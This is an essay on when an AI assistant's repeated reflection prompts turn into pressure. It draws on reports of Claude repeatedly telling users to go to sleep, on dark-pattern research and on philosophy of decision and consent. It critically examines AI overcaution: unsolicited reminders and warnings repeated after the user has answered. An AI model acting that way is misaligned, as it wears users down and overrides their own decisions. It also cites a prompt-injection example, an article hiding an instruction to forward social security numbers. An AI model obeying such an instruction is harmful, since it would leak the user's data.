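# When repeated reflection prompts from a conversational AI become pressure

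## What repeated reflection prompts are and why they raise a question

A reflection prompt is a question or remark meant to make someone reconsider a choice before acting on it. Friends, doctors and bank clerks use them, and so do conversational AI systems. For example, an assistant might ask a user whether she wants to wait a night before sending an angry email. The question takes a few seconds to answer and may save her a lot of trouble. If the assistant still has grounds for concern after she answers, it can drop the matter or ask again, but at some point repeated asking becomes pressure.

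In the spring of 2026, Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, kept telling users to go to bed, a crude version of this problem. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a Fortune report, described hundreds of Reddit users with the same experience, going back months. Some got a plain "get some rest" and others a longer, more personal message. One user posted this reply from Claude: "Now go to sleep again. Again. For the THIRD time tonight…" Another wrote that Claude often told them at about 8:30 in the morning to go to sleep and pick things up again in the morning. PCWorld's *Claude keeps nagging users to go to sleep* (2026) traced the habit back to at least March and to models from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.7.

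People disagreed about whether this was a fault. Some of the users in Quiroz-Gutierrez's report found the reminders thoughtful, while one quoted by PCWorld objected to a work tool with a personality that included "unsolicited bedtime enforcement". Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, called the behaviour a "bit of a character tic" in a post on X and said the company hoped to fix it in future models. Exame's *O Claude manda você dormir* (2026) dates the post to 11 May. According to IBM's *Why is Claude telling you to go to sleep?* (2026), he added that Claude sometimes told him to go to bed in the daytime, and that the advice was "very useful when right" but too "coddling" at times.

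Nobody has established the cause. Some users guessed that Anthropic had trained Claude to look after their wellbeing, and pointed to lines to that effect in the company's published constitution for the model. Others suspected that the company wanted to save computing power. Quiroz-Gutierrez thought both unlikely, partly because Claude gets no information about how much a person has been using it. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, told him that the model was probably repeating a phrase common in its training data. Leo Derikiants, who runs a small AI research lab, suggested that the company might have given the model hidden instructions, or that the model might tend to end conversations as they near the limit of what it can process at once. There is a precedent for a verbal habit that reflects no judgement about the user. Exame reports that OpenAI traced ChatGPT's stray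 mentions of goblins to the training of one optional personality, from which the habit spread to people who had never switched it on.

The evidence is also limited because it consists of complaints, which don't show how common the reminder is. PCWorld's own writer had never received it. It is also unclear whether the reminders have stopped. Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, reached "new highs" on measures of traits such as supporting user autonomy, but a model could do well on such a broad measure and still tell people to go to bed.

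The cause matters less here than the difference between a mistaken reminder and a repeated one, which complaints tend to blur. A reminder at 8:30 in the morning to go to sleep is wrong even if it is given only once. When a user gets a third such reminder at one in the morning, all three may be right that she would be better off asleep, but she may still have good reason to resent the third. Giving the AI more accurate information about the time would fix only the first problem.

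### Re-raising, nagging and attrition

Re-raising means bringing up a concern again after the user has had a chance to answer it. Repeating a warning within a single message is poor editing, but it doesn't count as re-raising because the user has had no chance to answer between the two warnings. The term isn't a criticism, since a good adviser re-raises some concerns.

The word "nagging" implies criticism. It means repeating a request that the person has already declined or answered. Its use in interface research goes back to 2018, when Gray, Kou and colleagues, in *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design*, collected 118 examples of "dark patterns", designs that work against users' interests. They sorted these into five strategies: nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action. Their text defines nagging as "a minor redirection of expected functionality that may persist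 over one or more interactions", so a single interruption could count. The summary in their figure has a redirection that "persists beyond one or more interactions", which means it has to continue. Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, included repetition when they described the category as "repeatedly making the same request to the user".

None of these wordings requires the user to have refused. Pop-ups often give her no proper way to refuse, which is much of what Gray and colleagues objected to. When Instagram asked people to turn on notifications, the only buttons were "Not Now" and "OK", so a user could postpone the question but never end it. Google asked for permission to collect location data at any time, with "Agree" and "Disagree" in plain view and a much smaller box for "Don't show again"; the easiest way to stop the question was to agree. In a conversation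 the user can answer in her own words, so it is fair to judge an assistant by the narrower, everyday sense of nagging, which is continuing to ask after she has replied.

Another example from Gray and colleagues is closer to the sleep reminders. When an Uber driver tried to stop for the day, the app urged him to keep going until he reached an arbitrary earnings target. The message has the form of a reflection prompt, because it is meant to make the driver reconsider a choice before he acts on it. It looks bad because it serves Uber's interest. Mathur and colleagues include this kind of benefit in their definition of dark patterns as designs that "benefit an online service by coercing, steering, or deceiving users".

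That definition excludes most assistants that prompt users out of concern, since telling a paying customer to close the laptop is unlikely to make money from her. But repetition affects the user in the same way whatever the motive. The website deceptive.design, which catalogues such practices, compares each interruption to a tax on people who do not want to comply. Every request takes a little time and attention, and these add up until the user may find it easier to give in, even against her own interests. She then gives way because she is tired of resisting rather than because she has found a reason to agree, which is persuasion by attrition.

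An assistant that repeats a request often enough could get a user to give in whether or not the request is right. Suppose each refusal burdens her by an amount *c* in time and irritation, she expects *n* more requests, and giving in would burden her by *L*. Giving in is then the smaller burden once *n* × *c* is greater than *L*. The merits of the request affect only *L*, and a large enough *n* will outweigh any *L*.

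With an assistant, though, the user can give in either by dropping her plan or by saying whatever makes the questions stop ("yes, I've considered everything, please just write it"). The second takes almost no effort, so by this reasoning it should happen first. Repeated prompts would then produce empty assurances well before they changed any plans, and an assistant that took those assurances at face value would learn nothing from them. Counting how often people comply does not help either, because, as Gray and colleagues note, nagging can do well in usability tests at the expense of the user's choice.

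The obvious remedy is a stopping rule, which sets when an assistant must stop raising a concern and what would justify raising it again. The rule needs both parts. Instagram's "Not Now" set no point at which the prompts would stop. A permanent "don't show again" stops the question but, taken literally, would also keep the assistant quiet if the user's situation changed completely the following week. Some Claude users tried to set the stopping point themselves by telling the assistant to stop, or by adding standing instructions not to comment on their sleep or energy. PCWorld found that the reminders ended for some users and continued for others.

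Users can also help decide in advance which prompts they get. *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) announced an optional page where users can review their own habits. They can set quiet hours or schedule a nudge to take a break after a certain time, and they can dismiss either one. The company describes these as "reminders of your own preferences". The page also occasionally shows questions, such as what the user would like to keep doing herself even if Claude were faster. A user who schedules a midnight nudge in the afternoon may find it as unwelcome as one of the sleep reminders, but she chose to receive it.

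### One conversation and five kinds of repetition

Most decisions that deserve a second thought are more complicated than when to go to bed. Suppose a user is leaving her job to start a business. She asks an assistant for a resignation letter, a budget, website copy, and help cashing out a pension. When she asks for the letter, the assistant asks whether her savings would last through a slow start. She replies that she has thought about it.

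Her short answer makes savings an acknowledged concern, meaning one the user has shown, through her words or actions, that she heard and understood. The assistant still doesn't know how much she has saved or what she concluded. She may have a year's expenses in the bank, or she may have thought about it for ten seconds and decided not to think about it any more. She has three more requests to make, and each gives the assistant an opening to mention savings again.

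Suppose it does mention them again. A rule that simply counted mentions would treat the following five acts alike:

- It checks that she heard. "Did you see my question about savings?" would make sense if she had skipped over the question and gone straight on to the budget. She didn't skip it.
- It repeats the concern. While writing the website copy, it asks once more whether her savings would carry her through a slow start.
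- It rewords the concern, and asks whether she feels her financial cushion is big enough.
- It adds a new reason. Say the figures she supplies for the budget show that her money would run out in four months, and the website copy announces a launch in nine. She may not have put those two numbers side by side.
- It raises the concern at a new and riskier step. She has moved from planning a business to cashing out a pension, which may be costly or impossible to undo, depending on the terms of her plan.

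Checking draws the user's attention to a question she may have missed. A new reason gives her something to think about that she did not have when she answered. When the pension comes up, she may know nothing new, but her earlier answer was about leaving a job, and it is at least debatable whether it also covered her retirement money. Plain repetition offers none of this, so it can only work by catching her in a different mood or by wearing her down.

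A reworded concern can look like a new reason, and AI systems can effortlessly produce any number of rewordings. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the new sentence contains anything missing from the old one that could reasonably change her decision. The four months and the nine months pass this test, but "financial cushion" doesn't. Sometimes a second wording helps because the first was vague or the user misread it. In that case, she hadn't understood the concern, and the assistant is checking that she now does.

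An AI could misuse new steps in a similar way. Almost any project can be divided into as many steps as one likes, so if every step justified asking again, the AI could keep asking indefinitely. A new step justifies another prompt only if it adds risk. Website copy commits her to very little, so it is a poor reason to bring up her savings again.

If the assistant asks how much she has saved because the budget needs an opening balance, it is doing the job she gave it, and the question raises no concern. Adding "are you sure?" would make the same question a reflection prompt.

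### Why more reflection is not always better

The case for prompting someone to reflect is stronger for the first prompt than for later ones, though a defender of persistence could argue that reflection is good for people and so more prompts can only improve their decisions. That argument draws on an attractive idea of autonomy, in which people govern themselves when they stand behind their desires and choices after considering them. Philosophers call this reflective endorsement. The woman in the example acts autonomously if she would still want to resign after looking squarely at her savings. One prompt gives her an occasion to look, and her answer is some evidence of where she stands. But if she endorses the choice, an assistant could always ask whether she endorses that endorsement, a regress that Harry Frankfurt's theory of the will has to stop somewhere. Repeated questions also begin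 to influence the answers they are supposed to elicit. If she says the fifth time that perhaps she'll wait a year, she may have seen something she missed before, or she may just want the conversation to end. Even a fifth "yes, I'm sure" could come from conviction or reflex. In either case, the assistant has helped produce her answer, so it has less reason than before to treat that answer as hers.

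There are four main views on where an assistant should stop: that one clear warning is enough, that asking again needs a new reason, that persistence should rise with the stakes, and that limits should be fixed in advance. People who accept everything above can still disagree about which view is right, largely because they disagree about three factual questions. The first is whether asking again persuades people or wears them down. The second is whether repeated prompts still make people think or lead to consent fatigue, where people who are asked to decide too often stop paying attention. The third is whether persistence from a machine affects people differently from persistence from another person.

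## The view that one clear warning is enough

The simplest stopping rule is to warn once. An adviser who sees a risk owes the other person a clear explanation of it. Once she has understood the warning and answered it, the adviser has done his duty and should respect her decision about her own affairs. The assistant asked the woman who is leaving her job about her savings, and she replied that she had thought about it. On this view, the assistant should write the letter, the budget and the website copy without asking about her savings again.

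People who hold this view may still think she is making a serious mistake, but one that is hers to make, since she will live with the result. The view is weaker when a decision affects other people. If she planned to put her clients' deposits into the business, her answer would be a much weaker reason for the AI to drop the subject.

The warning also has to be a good one. "Would your savings last through a slow start?" barely qualifies, because it doesn't tell her what the assistant is worried about. The assistant would do better to tell her that she will have no salary until the business earns something, that this may take longer than she expects, and that it would help to know how many months she can cover. An adviser who may speak only once has a strong reason to be clear, but he also has a reason to put every risk he can think of into one message, which she will then skim. The view therefore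 works only if he picks out the risk that matters most.

The obvious precedent for this view is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which imagines a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is merely dangerous, the bystander should warn him and let him choose. Mill's principle supports this view less than it seems to, because it restricts force rather than talk. Elsewhere in the book, he allowed others to offer a person "considerations to aid his judgment" and "exhortations to strengthen his will", and even to press these on him unasked, provided that he remains the final judge. So the woman's right to make the decision doesn't obviously include a right to make it undisturbed.

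Defenders of a single warning therefore also need the premise that repeating the question no longer helps her judgement once she has given an informed answer. Philosophers who have asked when a person can reasonably stop deliberating offer the best support for this premise.

### Frankfurt's regress

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. An addict who takes a drug may be acting on a craving that he does not want to act on. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for the wish to be moved to act by a particular desire. The woman in the example wants to resign, and she probably also wants to keep her salary. If she wants the desire to resign to be the one that moves her, then on Frankfurt's account that desire is truly her own when she acts on it.

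But a second-order volition is also a desire, and she can ask whether she wants to have it. Perhaps she wishes she were less attracted to risk. She can then ask whether she wants to have that wish, and so on without any logical limit. Frankfurt recognized this problem and wrote that only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" stop a person from going on for ever. He proposed that she can identify herself decisively with one of her desires, and that this commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, leaving no further question open about what she wants to want.

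Gary Watson argued in *Free Agency* (1975) that calling a commitment decisive is arbitrary. He said it just means refusing to consider higher-level desires, and does not explain why the desire at which a person stops should represent them better than the desires below it.

Frankfurt replied in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) with an example from arithmetic. Someone does a calculation, checks it and gets the same result. He could keep checking, but he may reasonably stop because he is confident of the answer, or because he thinks the small remaining chance of error isn't worth the effort of another check. Frankfurt then defined a decisive commitment as one that a person makes without reservation, in the belief that "no further accurate inquiry would require him to change his mind". Stopping then isn't arbitrary, because the person has reason to think that continuing would be useless.

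An assistant that keeps asking "are you sure?" recreates the regress from outside the person's own mind. The woman says that she wants to resign, then that she is sure, then that she has thought about why she is sure. If the assistant asks again because her first answer might have been thoughtless, it has the same reason to question her second answer and every answer after that. She can stop the series in her own head by making up her mind, but the assistant can always restart it in the conversation. She may then have to rely on what Frankfurt calls "saving fatigue" and stop because she is tired, with the questions still unanswered.

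This argument is incomplete, because a second answer can add evidence even when it proves nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the users who ask for a resignation letter have thought the decision through, and that they all say so when asked. Half of the other users say so too, and the rest admit they haven't. One assurance then raises the chance that a user has thought it through from one half to two thirds. If her second assurance were independent of her first, it would raise the chance to four fifths. But someone who said "I've thought about it" to get rid of the question will probably say it again for the same reason. If she always does, the chance stays at two thirds however often the assistant asks. A second check is most useful when it uses a different method, and asking "are you sure?" repeats the first one.

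Frankfurt's reply to the charge of arbitrariness only partly succeeds. It explains how a person can have a reason to stop reflecting, but it doesn't show that the reason is a good one. Someone who has thought for ten seconds may sincerely believe that more thought would change nothing. Watson instead located a person's standpoint in her values, meaning her judgements about what is worth doing. She can question those too, so his account also needs a stopping point.

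A partial success may be enough for the one-warning view. The assistant has to decide whether it can judge better than the woman can that her thinking is unfinished, not whether her commitment is wise. Usually it can't, because she knows how long she has been planning this and how many nights she has lain awake over it, while the assistant has one sentence from her.

### When it makes sense not to reconsider

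The philosopher of law Joseph Raz argued in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) that a decision gives the person who makes it a reason to act and also a reason "for disregarding further reasons and arguments". On this view, a woman who has concluded that resigning is best but is still weighing it up has not decided until she also judges that it is time to stop deliberating. When she tells the assistant that she has made up her mind, she is telling it both which option she prefers and that she has finished deliberating. If the assistant raises the same consideration again, it is asking her to resume the deliberation that her decision was meant to end.

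Raz didn't think decisions were irrevocable, since people usually leave room for important new information. He also didn't think that deciding on a foolish plan makes it sensible. A person who has made a bad decision still treats it as a reason to stop deliberating, but some further test is needed to tell whether she was right to stop.

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) gives a reason not to keep reopening a settled decision. People have limited time to think, and they need to coordinate with others and with their own future actions. Plans help because a person can settle one thing today and build on it tomorrow. For a woman who has decided to resign and start a business, the leaving date fixes the first month of her budget, which affects when her website has to launch, and a supplier may be relying on that date. If she reconsidered resigning whenever someone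 raised it, she would lose time and unsettle the other plans that depend on her decision.

Bratman's test is whether her habits of reconsidering serve her well over time. A good habit will sometimes lead her to leave a decision alone when another look would have saved her from a mistake. It can still have been rational for her not to look, just as it can be rational not to drive back and check the front door on the one day it was unlocked. So even if a third "are you sure?" would have changed her mind for the better, it doesn't follow that she was unreasonable to treat the matter as closed after the first.

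Richard Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) adds a reason to think that reopening a decision can do harm. Holton understood resolutions as intentions that people form partly to withstand inclinations they expect to have later. Someone who gives up smoking knows that he will want a cigarette. He may not foresee that his judgement will shift along with his desires, so that on the third day he sincerely thinks one cigarette would do no harm. If he reconsiders at that moment, he will probably smoke and believe he changed his mind for good reasons. Holton concluded that strength of will consists largely in not reconsidering. He thought it rational to hold firm against the temptations a resolution was meant to defeat, and to reconsider when the reasons for forming it no longer apply.

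Holton also distinguished reopening a resolution from recalling it. The former smoker can remind himself that he has quit, and even go over his reasons, without treating the matter as undecided. If he reopens the resolution, he suspends it and considers afresh whether to smoke.

An assistant's prompt can remind someone of a resolution or invite them to reconsider it. Suppose the woman decided in March to resign in June, and expected to lose her nerve the night before. That night she asks the assistant for her resignation letter. "You planned to hand this in on Friday, so shall I date it Friday?" reminds her of her resolution. "Are you sure you want to leave?" invites her to reconsider it just when she expected to be least reliable. If she wavers, the assistant may conclude that its question made her think. Holton would suspect weakness of will, which he defined as giving up a resolution too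 readily.

Her history could also be a reason to remind her. Perhaps she resolved in March to stay until she had saved a year's expenses, and she wants the letter tonight because of a dreadful meeting this afternoon. In that case, a reminder of what she said in March would support her resolution by slowing her down. Mill's "exhortations to strengthen his will" would include such a reminder.

An assistant often won't know which of these histories applies. That is a reasonable case for prompting her once, because she can then supply the history. If she answers that she has been planning this since March, asking again is more likely than before to weaken a carefully made resolution. The argument has limits, since many decisions are not resolutions, and a person who picked a leaving date at random has little resolve to lose. Bratman's point about the disadvantages of unsettling a plan is more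 relevant in that case.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, introduced in January 2026, says Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". For example, if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, it "can voice its concerns" but should still go along with the user's wishes and try to fix it that way. This is very close to what defenders of a single warning want.

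Anthropic also asks Claude to give weight to a user's "long-term flourishing", which could be a reason to repeat a warning. But it asks that this care not be paternalistic, and says it sees "various forms of paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful".

None of this guidance sets a number of warnings. An assistant that voiced its concern about savings in every reply, while writing everything the woman asked for, could claim to have followed the bug example literally, since it voiced its concerns and respected her wishes. Claude has to work out from the remarks on paternalism that this would be a poor way to treat her. The lack of a number fits Anthropic's general approach, which mostly prefers good judgement to strict rules. One of its arguments for that preference is that if it trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the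 person, Claude might come to see itself as something that "cares more about covering myself" than about helping. The argument applies quite well to repeated warnings, because a third warning about savings may also do more to protect the adviser than to inform the user.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) likens the assistant to a conscientious employee who doesn't agree to everything. It says the assistant "may politely push back" when a request seems to go against the user's best interests, "while remaining respectful of the user's final decisions". The word "final" suggests that the argument ends at some point, but the passage doesn't explain when a decision becomes final or whether the assistant may push back twice before it does.

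In one of OpenAI's worked examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved reply mentions that the industry is heavily regulated and then provides the plan, while the rejected reply begins with ethical questions. In another example, a user asks whether to break up with a partner. The approved reply leaves the decision to the user and asks what felt different when things started to change. OpenAI comments that this reflection prompt supports the user's autonomy in big life decisions. The rejected reply tells the user to move on to better things. So OpenAI doesn't object to prompting people to reflect, at least when they have asked for help with the decision.

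A third example shows a limit to deference. A user who has gone two nights without sleep feels close to "universal truths" and wants a flight to Iceland the next day. The approved reply offers no flights and encourages the user to rest and to talk to a professional or someone they trust. OpenAI treats the message as a possible sign of mania, and the one-warning view assumes that the person can weigh a warning. Mill made a similar exception in his bridge example for anyone who was delirious or too excited to reflect properly.

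OpenAI comes closest to limiting repetition in its guidance for assistants that carry out tasks. It advises against requiring "multiple confirmations by the user for trivial actions", because these could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". This supports the worry about empty assurances, but it covers permission for small actions rather than concerns about a person's plans. Cashing out a pension isn't trivial, so the advice would not forbid a second question about it.

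OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the October text on 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026. The company's summaries of these updates mention principles for teenage users, false premises, and clarity about what a model can do, among other things, but nothing about repeating a concern.

Both companies agree that the user's decision stands, but they are much less definite about whether the assistant must then stop repeating its warning. Their positions therefore didn't clearly rule out the sleep reminders, because Claude could tell a user to go to bed three times in a night and still do all the work she gave it.

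### Objections and replies

One objection is that the user may not have taken in the warning. People skim long replies, and a question at the bottom of a draft letter is easy to miss. Under the two-challenge rule in aviation and medicine, staff should repeat a safety concern that has gone unanswered. Defenders of a single warning can accept this objection, because their rule applies only once the user has acknowledged the concern. Until then, the assistant can still check that the user saw the warning.

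In an example from OpenAI, a user pastes in an article and asks for a summary, without noticing that the text also contains an instruction to search her email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The assistant writes the summary, points out the instruction, and says it will send nothing unless she asks again. Requiring her to ask again makes sense here because she may not know that she sent the instruction.

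Partial understanding is harder to deal with. The woman's answer about savings doesn't show that she knows what an early withdrawal from her pension might cost. Defenders of the view can reply that these are separate risks and that each deserves its own warning. This is fair, but it complicates the rule, because someone has to decide what counts as a separate risk.

The objection that she answered without thinking is more damaging. The view relies on an informed answer, and "I've thought about it" may be a reflex. One reply is that a right to decide includes a right to decide quickly. Frankfurt allowed that a person can reasonably stop when more checking isn't worth the effort, and she may have better uses for her evening than answering more prompts. Another reply is that asking again is a poor test for thoughtlessness, as the invented numbers illustrated. The assistant would learn more by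 asking a better question in the first place. "How many months of expenses have you saved?" is much harder to answer by reflex than "are you sure?"

The assistant can also reduce the damage from a thoughtless answer without raising the subject again. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the approved reply suggests archiving them instead so that the user can get them back if something goes wrong. An assistant helping with the pension could put the questions for her provider at the top of the withdrawal request, where she will see them before she sends it, without asking her to defend her decision.

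These replies don't fully answer the objection. If any acknowledgement closes the subject, the rule is easy to apply, but some people will come to harm after a careless "yes". If only a considered answer closes it, the assistant has to judge whether the user has considered enough, and the endless questions can begin again. Defenders of the view should probably choose the easy rule and admit that some people will make mistakes a second question would have prevented. How many depends on how second requests affect people, which experiments would have to test.

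Commitment can also be mere stubbornness. A person who believes that no further inquiry would change her mind may be wrong, and that belief may stop her from finding out. Bratman's account allows for this, because a habit of never reconsidering would serve most people badly. Holton's account also allows for it, because on his view a person can cling to a resolution after the reasons for it have gone.

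But an assistant can't tell whether someone is stubborn by repeating the question. A resolute person and a stubborn one will both say that they have decided, and both may become curter each time. They differ in how they respond when something changes. Suppose the budget shows that the woman's money would run out before her website launches. A resolute person would want to know that and would reconsider her plans, while a stubborn one would dismiss it. Raz, Bratman and Holton would not support a defender of one warning who insisted that the assistant withhold those figures because she had already answered a question about savings.

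## The view that asking again needs a new reason

Someone who defends a single warning but lets the assistant mention the budget figures has already moved towards a second view. On this view, each return to the subject should give the user something new to weigh, however many warnings came before. An assistant breaks this rule when it asks about savings again while working on the website copy. It follows the rule when it tells the user that her budget leaves five months uncovered before the launch, and again when a supplier later demands payment in advance and it points out how that changes her figures. By then the assistant has brought up money four times, and by this rule only the repeated question about savings was a fault.

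This view draws on the idea that offering someone a reason respects her autonomy in a way that other kinds of influence don't. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, with Nancy King, gave an influential version of this idea in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). They divided influence into persuasion, manipulation and coercion. Persuaders offer reasons, which the other person accepts or rejects on their merits, while coercers make a threat too serious to resist. Manipulation includes much of the influence that falls between the two. On their account, persuasion never takes control away from a person, coercion always does, and manipulation does so to varying degrees.

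*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Robert Noggle, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) quotes an example that shows how mild the middle cases can be. A physician makes it clear that refusing a drug will upset them. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms. The patient could have refused, though it would have been awkward. This looks a lot like an assistant asking "are you sure?" for the fourth time, with the prospect of yet another question in place of the physician's displeasure.

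### Pressure without threats or lies

Noggle sorts most definitions of manipulation into three groups, which describe it as bypassing a person's reason, tricking her, or putting pressure on her. Nagging is hard to fit into the first two. Its target nearly always notices it, and a teenager who nags for a new phone makes no secret of wanting one. Nagging fits the third group easily because it makes refusing unpleasant, even if the only consequence is more nagging.

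Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, whom Noggle also quotes, thought influence turns manipulative when someone stops trying to convince the other person in good faith and sets out to "procure or engineer the needed assent". This account works well for people but is hard to apply to a language model, since philosophers disagree about whether a model intends anything. Michael Klenk's account avoids this problem. He thinks manipulators are negligent because they use a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons to the person they are influencing. A company that ships an assistant which asks "are you sure?" after every answer, and never checks whether users learn anything from the repetition, is negligent in this sense whatever goes on inside the model.

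In *Manipulativeness* (2003), Marcia Baron started from character instead, treating manipulativeness as a vice in Aristotle's sense, where a virtue lies between two extremes. The manipulative person tries too hard to influence others, or does it in the wrong way or at the wrong time. The person at the other extreme withholds useful advice or lets a drunk guest drive home. An assistant that hid the budget gap because the woman had already answered a question about money would be closer to this second vice. Baron's model gives no formula for finding the middle, but it explains why silence isn't automatically respectful.

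Noggle has a good objection to using Baron's vice as a definition of manipulation. He imagines someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide for herself and has made it clear that she doesn't want them. This is too much influence, yet it doesn't seem to be manipulation. The example is also a problem for the new-reason view, because the view allows this behavior as long as each argument is new.

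Two thought experiments can distinguish convincing someone from wearing her down when nobody has threatened her or lied to her, though nobody can run either one in the middle of a conversation. The first is to consider whether hearing the point once, clearly stated, would have changed her mind. The second is to imagine that she knows no more questions are coming. If she now believes that four months of money won't last until month nine, she would still put off the launch, but if she only wanted some peace, she would go straight back to her plan.

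Neither test assumes that she is confused about what happened. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, treats manipulation as hidden influence. On the account it follows, people who are rationally persuaded understand why they changed their minds and come to endorse their new beliefs, while victims of manipulation feel "played". Someone who gives in to end the questions fits neither description, because she understands why she gave in but doesn't endorse it.

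Noggle's own theory has a similar gap. He thinks pressure is manipulative when it works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which is a kind of mistake. But a user who gives an empty assurance to stop the questions may just be choosing the smaller burden. If so, she has made no mistake, and on his theory nobody has manipulated her. Whether she was manipulated matters less for a stopping rule than the fact that her answer now depends on how many questions she expects, not on their content.

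### Does a yes count after repeated requests?

Much of the philosophical work on agreement after repeated requests comes from sexual ethics, where the wrongs are far more serious than anything an assistant does by asking about savings. The arguments are still useful because they separate the question of whether the pressure was wrong from the question of whether the agreement is valid.

Sarah Conly and Alan Wertheimer think agreement under emotional pressure generally counts. *Sulking into Sex* (Patwardhan, 2024) sets out their case but disagrees with them. Conly's examples include wheedling, importuning and browbeating. She thinks an honourable person wouldn't use these tactics, but that people who do are within their rights, because being vulnerable to one's family is "the price you pay for having an emotional relationship". Wertheimer attributes some unjustified anger to "the rough and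 tumble of life".

Clausen (2020), in *"Next Time" Means "No"*, gives the opposite answer. She discusses a woman's account of an evening with a man. By Clausen's count, the woman refused his sexual advances at least four times, both before and after complying with some of them. Clausen thinks the encounter was non-consensual because the woman refused and the man carried on, so her later compliance gave him no permission. In Clausen's view, other commentators missed the point by arguing about whether his power over her amounted to coercion.

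Patwardhan reaches a similar verdict through a longer argument about partners who sulk, with an air of blame, until the other person agrees to sex. In this argument, five conditions are together enough to undermine consent. The person expects some treatment unless she agrees, the treatment would wrong her, and the other party caused her expectation at least recklessly. She also agrees because she prefers agreeing to being treated that way, and her preference is reasonable, which it isn't if she has an easy remedy.

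Patwardhan argues that blaming a partner for refusing is often wrong even if the partner never gives in, and that if the partner does give in, acting on the agreement is a further wrong. Someone could take a middle position by accepting the first claim and rejecting the second. The agreement would then be valid but defective, so the person who asked may rely on it but owes an apology for how he got it.

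Patwardhan's conditions mostly don't fit an assistant. One more question about savings hardly wrongs the woman, though a long run of them might. She can close the window, whereas a sulking partner is in the next room and the mood may last for days. Clausen's case also involved physical contact after a refusal, which is a violation in itself. But Conly's defence doesn't cover an assistant's pestering either. Conly excuses it as a burden that comes with intimacy, and an assistant that helps with budgets has no intimate relationship with the woman.

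The larger difference is that consent, as Patwardhan defines it, releases someone else from a duty. If the woman decides after five prompts to stay in her job for a year, she has changed her own plan without releasing the assistant from anything. It makes little sense to call that decision void, and she can reverse it tomorrow. The in-between answer fits best here. Her decision stands, but the assistant has reason to make it easy to undo, perhaps by keeping the letter ready and telling her that its questions shouldn't settle the matter.

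Real consent is at issue when the assistant asks permission to act. Suppose it can send her email, and it asks whether it may hold the resignation until Monday. She refuses. It asks twice more, and she types "fine". She has now apparently allowed it to interfere with something she told it to do, and Clausen's answer looks much more plausible. The assistant should go by the refusal unless something new came up between her refusal and her "fine". Israel (2024) gives a further reason, arguing that valid consent requires justified trust that the other party will stay within its scope. An assistant that has just treated her refusal as provisional has given her less reason for that trust.

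Drawing on work by Celia Kitzinger and Hannah Frith, Clausen also notes that people seldom refuse with a bare "no". They hesitate, soften the refusal, offer an excuse or suggest another time, and in ordinary life everyone understands them. This applies fully to conversations with an assistant. "I've thought about it" is a normal way of declining to discuss something, and an assistant that takes it as an invitation to ask what the user concluded has misread the user.

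### When good reasons intrude

So far the view assumes that a new and relevant reason is always welcome, or at least harmless. Tsai (2014) denies this in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*. He argues that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic if it comes from distrust of her ability to handle the matter, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on something that is hers to work out.

Suppose the woman opened the budget to check for herself whether she can afford her plan. She has typed in her rent and is about to add the launch date when the assistant tells her that her money won't last. The remark is new, true and important, but it also does thinking that she had set out to do herself, and it suggests that she would have missed a five-month gap. The intrusion would be worse if she had spent years with a manager who finished her sums for her.

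An assistant may not distrust anyone, in which case it wouldn't meet Tsai's condition about motive. A company can still build distrust into its product by having the assistant interrupt as though no user could be trusted to finish a calculation. A user may also feel distrusted when nobody has judged her.

Colin Marshall reaches a related conclusion about politics in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*. He discusses beliefs that people keep largely for personal reasons, such as belonging to a group, while priding themselves on having reasoned their way there. He argues that a persuader who ignores the personal reasons is insensitive, one who brings them up is rude, and one who quietly works on them is manipulative. A decision to start a business can be tied to a person's idea of herself in much the same way. If the woman is leaving because she can't bear to be an employee any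 longer, increasingly precise facts about her savings may be new to her and still not address what she cares about. Marshall favours persuasion on the whole, but he thinks there is a presumption against it in these cases, which other considerations can outweigh.

Withholding reasons can also be insulting. This is a fair reply to Tsai but doesn't refute Tsai's argument, which never claimed that all persuasion is paternalistic. *The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley 2026), a dissertation about changing people's minds on moral questions, starts from the premise that trying to persuade others is an essential way of recognizing them as rational agents. Keeping quiet about the five months because she might be upset would treat her as someone who can't handle a simple calculation.

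A better reply accepts Tsai's thesis but explains the wrong differently. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a comment on his paper, argues that objectionable persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will, rather than because it damages the value of her life. If that is right, she can remove the wrong by saying what she wants. The assistant might tell her it has noticed something about her timing, and ask whether she'd like to hear it now or finish the budget first. Marshall similarly thinks fully informed consent to being persuaded can remove the disrespect.

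The offer is itself an interruption, and few people could hear that something is wrong with their timing and calmly go back to entering their rent. She also can't know whether a reason is worth hearing until she has heard it, which makes a general instruction such as "stop talking about money" hard to interpret. It clearly rules out another question about her savings, but she may not have meant it to rule out being told that she had entered her monthly rent as an annual figure. Most people would want to know about that mistake, and the assistant can point it out in one sentence without reopening the question of whether to resign.

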